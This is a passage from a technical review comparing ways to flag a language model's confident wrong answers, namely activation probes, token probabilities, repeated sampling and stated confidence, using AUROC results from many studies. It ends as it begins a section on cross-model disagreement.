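
After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance (interval 0.51 to 0.73). Probes trained on SelfAware did no better than chance at any layer, but their training data contained only 18 replies graded as correct. For the probes trained on TriviaQA, the meaning of "correct" also changed, from stating a fact in training to admitting doubt in testing. Their failure at the final layer could be due to that change as much as to missing information. The weak signal at layer 8 is too uncertain to use as a detector.

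## Whether activation probes catch errors that the outputs hide

Chauhan's probes mostly failed on unanswerable questions. A model calculates its token probabilities from the activations of its last layer, so those activations contain at least as much information about errors as the probabilities do. However, a probe still has to find that information, and published results differ on how much probes add to the output-level signals.

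### The argument from information

Let y record whether an answer is right, h the final activations, p the token probabilities that the model calculates from them, and s an error signal calculated from p. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, gives:

I(y; s) ≤ I(y; p) ≤ I(y; h)

I(y; h) is the mutual information between y and h, the average reduction in uncertainty about y from learning h. Further calculation on h can lose information about y but cannot add any. For an answer of several tokens, h covers every position where the model chose a token, and the chosen tokens themselves.

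The last step, calculating the signal s from the token probabilities p, probably loses the most information. Llama-3.1-8B turns 4,096 activation values into about 128,000 token probabilities, and in principle the full list of probabilities determines those values almost completely. A typical token-probability signal keeps only the probability of the token the model wrote. This may be why Huang and colleagues could still detect some confident errors from the entropy of the whole distribution.

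The theorem covers a single pass through the model. Repeated sampling and P(True) need further passes, each with its own activations. The question's activations across all layers and positions determine how often the model would give each answer, but computing those frequencies requires running the model again for every token of every sample. A probe cannot do that in one small calculation.

The theorem also limits what activations can add. The model calculates them from text, so a good enough classifier given only the question and the answer could match any probe. Probes can still be useful if activations make the information easier to extract.

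### Why a trained probe can do worse than the outputs

Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B, and a single activation h gives the difference between their scores. The model picks A if h is positive and B if it is negative. The probability of the chosen answer is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−|h|))

The token probability of the model's answer is 0.95 when the activation h is 3 or −3, and 0.55 when h is 0.2 or −0.2. If most errors have h near zero, token probability detects them well. A logistic regression on h cannot, because it gives one of 3 and −3 the highest risk score and the other the lowest, with the uncertain answers in between. Real probes use thousands of activations, and some of these may vary with |h|, but this is not guaranteed.

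A more flexible classifier can represent such a relationship but needs more labelled data. Li, Ma and Wang trained several classifiers on the same activations of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using 1,750 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.829, while a neural network with three hidden layers had 0.783.

Most probes also use only one layer, and the best layer for prepared statements is not always the best for the model's own text. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got closely matching results. The probe on layer 20 of OPT-6.7b was the most accurate of the five layers tested on prepared true and false statements. On 245 sentences the model had generated, it had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.77 for the last layer.

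### Choosing a right answer the model rarely gives

The best-known claim that activations contain more than the outputs reveal comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They used a probe to choose among a model's own answers to a question. In some cases the probe chose the right answer even though the model usually gave a wrong one. They say this hints that the model knows the right answer but something causes it to generate the wrong one.

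This is evidence about errors that a model repeats often. But the probe can only choose among the sampled answers, so the method can't select the right answer if every sample gives the same wrong one.

Choosing between answers to the same question is also easier than flagging errors. Suppose a probe gives higher scores to answers that are more likely to be right. On one question, the right answer scores 0.9 and the wrong one 0.8. On a harder question, the right answer scores 0.4 and the wrong one 0.3. The probe's scores pick out the right answer both times, but no single threshold separates right answers from wrong ones, because the wrong answer to the first question scores higher than the right answer to the second. An overseer usually sees only one answer per question, so they need scores that are comparable across questions.

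### Unanimous errors on financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested whether probes can flag errors that a model repeats in every sample. The main dataset, FinQA, contains questions that financial analysts wrote about company filings. The model reads an excerpt with a table, finds the relevant figures and uses them to calculate an answer, such as a percentage change. It writes out its reasoning before giving a number.

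Three models answered about 6,100 questions each. For each question, Wang generated one answer by choosing the most probable token at every step, then sampled eight more at temperature 0.7. The first answer counted as unanimous if all eight samples matched it. An automatic grader accepted numbers within 2% of the reference and allowed for differences in units. A comparison with a judge model on 120 answers suggested that 4% to 6% of the grades were wrong.

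| Model | Right answers | Unanimous answers | Unanimous and wrong | Share of errors that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 82% | 19% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 36% | 5% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68% | 72% | 14% | 44% |

The last column, calculated from Wang's counts, gives the share of errors that sampling consistency misses when any disagreement between samples is flagged. It misses most of Qwen's errors but few of Llama's, even though the two models are about the same size and answered the same kind of question.

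Wang then trained a logistic regression to predict correctness from the activations two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the tokens of the answer. A second probe used only the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Questions about the same filing never appeared in both the training and test data. The output-level signals were three versions of token probability and P(True), and Wang also trained a classifier that combined all four. These are the AUROC values among unanimous answers:

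| Model | Best single output signal | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe on the answer scored 0.13 to 0.15 higher than the best single output signal, and every 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Some of the errors were refusals, such as a statement that the filing did not give the figure, but leaving these out changed the difference by only about 0.01.

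Selecting unanimous answers puts the output-level signals at a disadvantage, for the reason given in connection with Tan and colleagues. Wang's review test avoids this problem because it ranks all answers without using the eight samples. Suppose a company can check only the 20% of answers that a signal rates as riskiest. These are the shares of errors it would catch:

| Model | Errors | P(True) | Combined output signals | Probe on the answer |
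|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | All | 37% | 38% | 45% |
| | Unanimous | 23% | 25% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | 36% | 38% | 38% |
| | Unanimous | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | All | 32% | 38% | 44% |
| | Unanimous | 22% | 22% | 33% |

Checking answers at random would catch 20% of the unanimous errors. For Llama, the output-level signals caught fewer because they directed the reviewer to visibly uncertain answers. The probe did better for all three models but still missed 60% to 74% of these errors.

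Splitting the review between the two kinds of signal helped little. Wang tried first checking the answers that the output-level signals rated riskiest, then using the probe to choose the rest of the 20%. This caught 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe alone, and all three confidence intervals included zero. For Llama, it also reduced the share of unanimous errors caught from 26% to 16%, because most of the review went to visibly uncertain answers.

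### Which financial errors the probe detected

Wang sorted the unanimous errors by comparing the model's reasoning with the correct calculation. The ranges below cover all three models, except that those for scale errors and refusals leave out Llama, which produced too few of either to test.

| Type of error | Share of unanimous errors | Probe AUROC | Combined output signals AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
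| Computation: right figures, wrong result | 38–53% | 0.70–0.74 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Selection: a needed figure is missing | 27–38% | 0.66–0.76 | 0.57–0.69 |
| Sign: a rise reported as a fall, or the reverse | 11–12% | 0.74–0.81 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Scale: wrong by a power of ten | 3–4% | 0.72–0.73 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Refusal | 4–10% | 0.83–0.98 | 0.84–0.96 |

The probe outperformed the output-level signals most on computation and sign errors, where those signals were close to chance. Unlike the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, these errors are mistakes in a procedure, such as subtracting two figures in the wrong order. The model's activations may contain traces of such a mistake even if every later token has a high probability. Probes could therefore work better on confident calculation errors than on false facts the model has learned, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

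The evidence was weaker on a second dataset, TAT-QA, whose questions are shorter and more often ask for a figure already in the table. Among unanimous answers, the probe scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the best single output signal, but there were only 44 to 74 errors per model and two of the three confidence intervals included zero. Over all answers, the probe and the combined output signals were statistically indistinguishable. Among answers that varied between samples, the combined output signals scored higher than the probe for all three models.

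### Question difficulty

A probe can predict errors by detecting questions that models tend to get wrong, without detecting whether the answer is correct. Wang tested for this by fitting the same kind of probe to a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights. That probe still had an AUROC of 0.625 on 800 questions, presumably because the activations reflected features of the text such as its length. Wang therefore uses about 0.63 instead of 0.5 as the baseline for the trained model's probes. The control covered all answers, so the baseline for unanimous answers could be different.

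The probe on the last token of the prompt is applied before there is an answer, so it is more informative about difficulty. It accounts for most of the answer probe's lead over the best output signal among unanimous answers. For Qwen, the best single output signal scored 0.615, the probe before the answer 0.727 and the probe on the answer 0.766, so about three-quarters of the lead was available before the model wrote anything. For Llama, nearly all of the lead was available at that point.

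*Masked by Consensus* suggests that this early information may not be specific to the model being tested. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations for the question or another model's. On standard evaluations, both kinds of probe did about equally well. Ashuach and colleagues suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, which would hide any advantage of using a model's own activations.

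Two other studies included difficulty in the baseline. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used categories of questions on which accuracy ranged from 20% to 62%. Predictions of correctness from activations were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those from the best baseline built from features of the prompt, a difference within the variation between test sets. Among obscure questions, they were 2.5 points less accurate than the baseline. The paper suggests that correctness need not appear in the activations because it depends on the world, unlike refusal, which the model itself determines and which must therefore appear there.

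*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions of which questions a model would answer correctly once the baseline included question difficulty. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot do. So probes can detect something about the answer itself, at least in these models.

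An overseer benefits from knowing that a question is hard, however they learn it. But if difficulty explains most of a probe's advantage, a classifier trained on the question text might do as well without access to the model. Wang did not test such a classifier on FinQA.

### Combining a probe with semantic entropy

On shorter questions, Phillips and colleagues tested whether a probe helps a system decide when to withhold an answer. Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations for the question, before the model had answered. These are the AUROC values on TriviaQA, with the rank correlation between the two signals:

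| Model | Rank correlation | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.54 | 0.888 | 0.844 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.51 | 0.813 | 0.884 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.823 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.34 | 0.752 | 0.752 |

Neither signal was better on every model. For Qwen, the probe's scores varied widely among answers with a semantic entropy of zero, and were often higher for the wrong ones. Phillips and colleagues show this in a plot but do not report how well the probe separated right answers from wrong ones within that group.

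They combined the two scores with another logistic regression. For each target error rate between 5% and 30%, they chose a threshold on one set of questions and measured the error rate among the answered questions in another set. If the target is 10% and the system gets 18% of its answers wrong, the gap is 8 percentage points. They averaged this gap over all the targets.

In most comparisons, adding the probe reduced the gap and improved the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. The comparisons covered three datasets and three baselines: token probability, semantic entropy and a semantic entropy probe. For Ministral on BioASQ, the combined scores reached lower error rates than the entropy-based signals alone and followed the targets more closely.

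The main exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where adding the probe did not reliably reduce the gap. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe is harder to calibrate when the model's accuracy is low. They trained the final combination on the same questions as the probe, which makes the combination's results slightly optimistic.

These results show that the probe and semantic entropy do not catch exactly the same errors, but Phillips and colleagues do not report how many errors both miss.

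### Adding activations to a strong baseline

Li, Ma and Wang tested probes against a stronger output-level baseline. It combined token probabilities, agreement between samples, the answer's text and format, the question's text and, in one task, the model's stated confidence. They trained a separate classifier on each kind of information, combined the classifiers' scores, and measured how much AUROC rose when they added a probe's score.

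One study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its identifier in a public catalogue. The grader counted an answer as wrong if it contained a nonexistent identifier that the model had not copied from the prompt. A real identifier for the wrong entry counted as right, so the task measured fabrication more than accuracy. The second task was multiple choice.

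Li, Ma and Wang report that adding the probe to the baseline improved error detection on the identifier task by 0.0040 for Llama and 0.0016 for Qwen, or 0.0043 for Qwen with a different way of extracting its activations. On multiple choice, with the model's full response included in the baseline, the gains were about 0.039 for Llama and 0.028 for Qwen. The probe alone scored 0.91 to 0.94 on the identifier task, higher than on multiple choice, even though it added less to the baseline there.

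### Why the studies disagree

The gain on the identifier task is small largely because there was little room for improvement. Qwen's baseline already had an AUROC of 0.989, so a perfect probe could add only 0.011. A classifier that saw only the identifier scored 0.983. Li, Ma and Wang say memorised identifiers are one possible explanation for the high scores, but they did not separate memorisation from generalisation.

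The share of wrong–right pairs that a signal puts in the wrong order is 1 minus its AUROC. Dividing the gain in AUROC by this share gives the net proportion of misordered pairs that the activations corrected. The table shows this proportion for both studies. Wang's baseline contains only token probabilities and P(True).

| Task | Model | Baseline | With activations | Gain | Misordered pairs corrected |
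|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |
| FinQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.794 | 0.089 | 30% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.749 | 0.792 | 0.043 | 17% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.724 | 0.796 | 0.072 | 26% |
| TAT-QA | Qwen3-8B | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.017 | 6% |
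| | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.758 | 0.781 | 0.023 | 10% |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.704 | 0.714 | 0.010 | 3% |

On this scale, the difference between Li, Ma and Wang's two tasks almost disappears. When they used different sets of identifiers for training and testing in the identifier task, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.029, which again corrects 15% of the misordered pairs. They also changed how they labelled the answers in that version, so it doesn't isolate the ceiling effect.

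The strength of the baseline explains another part of the conflict, because activations can add a lot when the baseline leaves out useful signals. When Li, Ma and Wang took two signals out of Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, token probabilities and agreement between samples, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568 and the gain from activations rose from 0.029 to 0.257. But the AUROC of the baseline and activations combined fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

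Wang's combined baseline leaves out repeated sampling because it requires eight extra answers. The omission matters most for Llama on FinQA, where agreement between samples scored 0.820, higher than the probe and the output-level signals combined. For Qwen, agreement scored only 0.651. The omission matters little among unanimous answers, since they all have the same agreement score.

Both studies also averaged over all answers, which can hide a gain on confident errors. In Wang's results for Llama on FinQA, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of the combined output signals by 0.02 over all answers and by 0.16 among unanimous ones, which contained 13% of the errors. AUROC is an average over errors, so improving detection by 0.16 for 13% of them raises the overall AUROC by only 0.02 if detection of the rest is unchanged.

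Li, Ma and Wang planned to measure the gain at different levels of token probability, but they did not complete the analysis because a numerical fault affected the probabilities they needed. The gain on confident errors could be larger than the small average gain they found, but they provide no direct evidence that it is.

The tasks may explain the remaining difference. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes beat output-level signals on questions about common misconceptions but only matched them on standard question answering. That experiment used supplied answers rather than ones the model generated, so its results may not apply to a model's own errors.

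The results also suggest that the two kinds of signal overlap. On the multiple-choice task, Qwen's baseline scored 0.82 and its probe 0.83. If both signals were normally distributed with equal spread, and were independent among right answers and among wrong ones, combining them would give a score of about 0.91, but the actual combination scored 0.85. The same calculation for Qwen3-8B on FinQA gives 0.83, and the actual score was 0.79. Imperfect training of the combination could explain some of the shortfall, but most of it probably comes from errors that both signals rank as relatively safe and correct answers that both rank as risky.

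### Transfer between tasks

The researchers trained all these probes on examples from the same task they used for testing. When Wang trained a probe on FinQA and tested it on TAT-QA, or the reverse, AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16. The transferred probe usually did worse than the output-level signals on the new task, even though both datasets require calculations from company reports and the language model was the same.

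Dubanowska and colleagues found a larger drop. They trained a logistic regression probe on the activations of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model using RAGTruth, which includes question answering, summaries and texts written from structured data. The probe scored 0.80 on other RAGTruth examples and 0.51 on SQuAD. It had probably learned to recognise the task, since a rule that flagged every text written from structured data scored 0.71 on RAGTruth, and a separate probe identified those texts perfectly from the activations.

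More realistic training examples have not solved the problem. Servedio and colleagues point out that many of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements were implausible, such as the claim that zebras fly. They built harder examples by choosing false statements to which the model assigned a high probability, and also collected answers that the model had generated. They conclude that probes still have difficulty generalising to the model's own answers.

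One possible explanation is that correctness corresponds to different activation patterns in different tasks. *Correctness Is a Direction*, an early version of a paper by Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), compares the average difference between activations for right and wrong answers on school science, biology and common misconceptions. In two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the directions of these three differences were nearly perpendicular. But the paper's current listed title includes the words "Mostly Not" and contradicts the early version's main claim, so this explanation needs independent support.

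A developer therefore needs graded answers from every task the probe will run on, including enough confident errors to train and test it. Such errors can be scarce when the model is accurate. On TAT-QA, Wang had 1,138 questions per model but found at most 74 unanimous errors.

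## Whether a model's stated confidence is separate evidence

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, whereas a probe needs access to activations and graded answers from the task. The model's stated confidence is useful alongside other signals if it reveals errors they miss. But it could just repeat what token probabilities and samples already show, or depend mostly on how the request is worded.

### Three signals on the same questions

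Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with sampling consistency and activation probes. They fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before running the tests. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions each. Three sets tested factual recall: PopQA questions about popular subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and the hard questions of SimpleQA. The other three contained grade-school mathematics and the easier and harder levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

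In the main measure of stated confidence, the models chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed probability. Across all test questions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.086 with the probe's score. The paper's introduction gives that figure for the correlation with both the probe and the samples, but its appendix gives it for the probe alone. The paper describes the agreement between samples and probes only as moderate in most combinations of model and task.

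Ghosh and colleagues trained the probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was above the median, which explains some of the probes' moderate agreement with the samples. The 0.086 therefore shows that stated confidence barely follows the inconsistency that the probes predict. It does not measure how stated confidence relates to a probe trained on correctness.

Rescaling each signal to match accuracy within each combination of model and task raised the correlation to 0.83. The paper attributes most of this rise to differences in difficulty. After rescaling, both signals are high on easy tasks and low on hard ones, even if they differ on individual questions.

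### The wording of the request

Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If the three requests measured the same thing, their results should correlate strongly, and the threshold was 0.60. The correlations were 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and the choice to pass, and −0.07 between numbers and the choice to pass.

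The models' stated confidence also conflicts with their choices to answer or pass. With a probability p of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above two-thirds. A model that is 90% sure should therefore answer, since it would earn 0.7 points on average. But the models passed on 26.8% of the answers rated 90 or higher.

The numerical ratings varied little, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. This alone would keep their correlations low. It doesn't explain the weak correlation between the labels and the choice to pass, so the form of the request probably matters too.

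Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found a similar inconsistency across models. Twenty models rated their confidence numerically on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and decided whether to keep or withdraw their answers on a separate test. How well a model's ratings separated right from wrong answers was uncorrelated with how well its decisions did so (rank correlation 0.00). The two tests differed in their questions as well as their response format, so wording may not be the only cause.

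Stated confidence can depend even on how the answer is written. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters two accepted forms of the same correct TriviaQA answer. Stated confidence averaged 11 percentage points higher for the dataset's standard form than for the first listed alternative.

### Good calibration with poor sorting

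A well-calibrated signal can still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), has a standard decomposition that makes this clear:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

If we group answers by stated confidence, let wₖ be the share of answers in group k, fₖ their confidence, oₖ the share that are right, and o the share right overall. Then:

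- reliability = Σ wₖ(fₖ − oₖ)², the calibration error, which should be low;
- resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − o)², which measures how well the groups separate right from wrong answers and should be high;
- uncertainty = o(1 − o), which depends only on overall accuracy.

Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers right and always states 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its resolution is zero and its Brier score is 0.21. If it instead states 95% confidence for half its answers and 45% for the other half, and those halves are 95% and 45% correct, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its resolution rises to 0.0625 and its Brier score falls to 0.1475.

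Ghosh and colleagues calculated these quantities on 842 test questions for which all three signals were available. The models got 28% of them right.

| Signal | Expected calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but half the resolution of sampling consistency. This is because rescaling a signal to match accuracy moves every score towards the overall average when the signal barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The resulting scores are well calibrated, but an overseer cannot use them to choose which answers to check.

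Stated confidence can also distinguish right predictions from wrong ones about as well as a probe does, yet be less well calibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the AUROC was 0.756 for a probe and 0.758 for an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model's stated confidence, but their calibration errors were 0.044 and 0.093. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Rescaling can correct that kind of overconfidence, but it cannot make a signal better at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones.

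### Why a low correlation gives little protection

Stated confidence that is high for nearly every answer will miss nearly every confident error, so a correlation of 0.086 with the other signals doesn't show that it would catch errors they miss.

In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, an overseer who flagged every answer with a numerical rating below 90 would flag about 12.5% of answers. If the ratings had no relation to correctness, this would catch about 12.5% of the errors that the other signals had missed, the same share as checking that many answers at random.

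The paper's analysis of disagreements doesn't change this conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues counted the answers for which rescaled stated confidence and sampling consistency fell on opposite sides of 50%. Stated confidence was the lower of the two in 90 of 831 cases and the higher in 9. They attribute most of this imbalance to the cutoff, so it is weak evidence that stated confidence reflects uncertainty that sampling misses. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, rescaled stated confidence never rose above 50%, so it had to be the lower one whenever the two measures fell on opposite sides. All 90 cases came from two combinations, and the counts do not separate right answers from wrong ones.

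To test more directly whether stated confidence can expose a model's errors, Kim and Kang gave models answers and asked for the probability that each was correct. On average, the models gave the correct answer only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and they gave the two equal confidence in 46% of pairs. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one, so its stated confidence would often have missed the error even after it was shown the correct answer.

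### How a model computes its stated confidence

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that even when the request for confidence comes after the answer, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 forms most of its assessment before it reaches the request. The activations at the first token after the answer already contain the assessment, and the model later retrieves it to write a rating, so the request prompts little fresh checking.

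Several interventions support this account. The researchers took activations at that position from a low-confidence answer and inserted them after a high-confidence one. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another test, they stopped the position that produces the rating from attending to the question and answer. This changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more often than a control did. Blocking its attention to the first token after the answer changed the rating about 21% of the time. They found similar evidence in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

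However, stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

A later experiment, reported in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), casts doubt on whether this extra information helps detect errors. Models gave an answer and a confidence rating. In a separate step, they chose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". The main test used multiple-choice questions and four models without extended reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3.

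Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict and tested what the remainder predicted. He then did the reverse. These are the median AUROCs over eight combinations of model and dataset:

| Remaining signal | Predicting correctness | Predicting whether the model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
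| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

Therefore, once token probability is known, stated confidence helps predict whether the model will stand by its answer, but not whether the answer is right. For these models, this is the most direct evidence that stated confidence adds little to error detection. The test averages over all answers, so it could miss a small benefit on confident errors.

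Two other papers found a similar gap between activations and stated confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found one direction in a model's activations that tracked accuracy and another, nearly perpendicular to it, that tracked stated confidence. Perpendicular directions can still produce correlated scores, so this alone doesn't show that the signals are independent. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect when a model was working from corrupted input. On that task, stated confidence worked as a yes-or-no check of whether the output looked plausible.

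### Where stated confidence does better

Whether stated confidence outperforms token probability depends on how researchers measure token probability. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they calculated its token probability. With just the bare question before the answer, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. With the prompt that had actually produced the answer, token probability averaged 0.757. Changing the preceding text reversed which signal was better in eight of 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only reversals supported by the confidence intervals. An overseer would normally record probabilities as the model writes its answer, and in that setting token probability was better on average.

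Stated confidence has stronger support in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters, on 17 tasks. Their combined score was the average of sampling consistency and stated confidence. With several samples, they averaged the confidence stated for the most common answer. These are the AUROC values:

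| Tasks | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Consistency, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Science and engineering | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with sample agreement, using two samples, beat either signal alone with eight. This is partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. The rank correlation between the signals also rises with more samples. But the combination still leads by 0.04 to 0.07 with eight samples, so stated confidence adds some information that sample agreement lacks.

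Del and colleagues don't report results for unanimous wrong answers, where this information would matter most. They also compared six ways of obtaining the rating, and found modest differences in average AUROC of 0.04 to 0.06 within each group of tasks. However, two methods with the same AUROC can still produce different ratings for the same answer.

Kumaran's results for reasoning models are also mixed. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did in four of the seven available comparisons. He suggests that the probability of the final answer captures only a small part of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. But in 15 of 16 cases, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether the model would keep its answer than of whether the answer was correct.

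### Frontier models

Stated confidence is more informative in some frontier models than in the small Qwen models. Cacioli collected ratings from 33 models on up to 1,500 MMLU questions each. AUROC was 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.649 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.498 for the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) gives Brier scores, which can be compared with the score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of the questions right, so always stating 76% would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. It scored 0.103, which is 44% lower. The same calculation gives a 35% reduction for GPT-5 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the Qwen models of Ghosh and colleagues, the reduction was 15%, even after rescaling. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.247 it would have got by always stating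 its accuracy.

Confident errors can persist even when a model's confidence ratings improve. Cacioli examined 80 questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Its successor, Opus 4.5, answered 35% of them correctly. On the rest, average confidence fell only from 89% to 81%, so flagging answers below 70% confidence would probably still miss most of these errors.

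Models that state the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested several models on 102 chart-reading items built from 34 questions. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%. Fable 5 stated 89% and got 97% right.

These studies of frontier models measure stated confidence on its own, so they don't show whether it misses the same errors as repeated sampling or activation probes do.

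### Training stated confidence to follow the samples

Some researchers train models to state a confidence that matches how consistently they answer. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) added hedges such as "possibly" to sampled answers based on how well the samples agreed, then trained the model on the result. This method doesn't require labels showing which answers are correct.

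Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train models to state confidence that matches the consistency of their sampled answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average score over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve the match.

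This training makes the consistency signal available without repeated sampling, but it also tends to teach the model the signal's errors, because a wrong answer repeated in every sample gets a high confidence target. Liu and colleagues partly counteract this by also rewarding correct answers and confidence that matches accuracy.

Training stated confidence on correctness can avoid the problem. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) drew ten answers per question from Gemma 3 4B and set the target confidence by how many were correct. Despite the title, the targets measure correctness rather than agreement between answers, so a wrong answer repeated ten times gets a target of 5%.

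The planned version of the experiment trained only on questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly all the confidence targets were high. AUROC on new TriviaQA questions fell from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli included the other questions in an unplanned follow-up, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model stated a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. A probe on the original model's middle layer had scored 0.837 on the same test questions, so the trained ratings still left out some of the information in the activations.

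## Whether other models make the same confident errors

Token probabilities, repeated samples, stated confidence and activations all come from the model that wrote the answer. If they fail for the same reason, adding more of them won't expose that model's most confident errors, and a useful check has to come from outside the model. The easiest one is another language model. Chauhan's judge models, for example, caught some errors that repeated sampling missed. But developers train most models on similar text, so a second model may have learned the same falsehoods.

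### Comparing answers across models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, built an error signal from the answers of several models. Let S(A, A) be the average similarity between answers sampled from model A, and S(A, others) the average similarity between A's answers and those of other models. Then:

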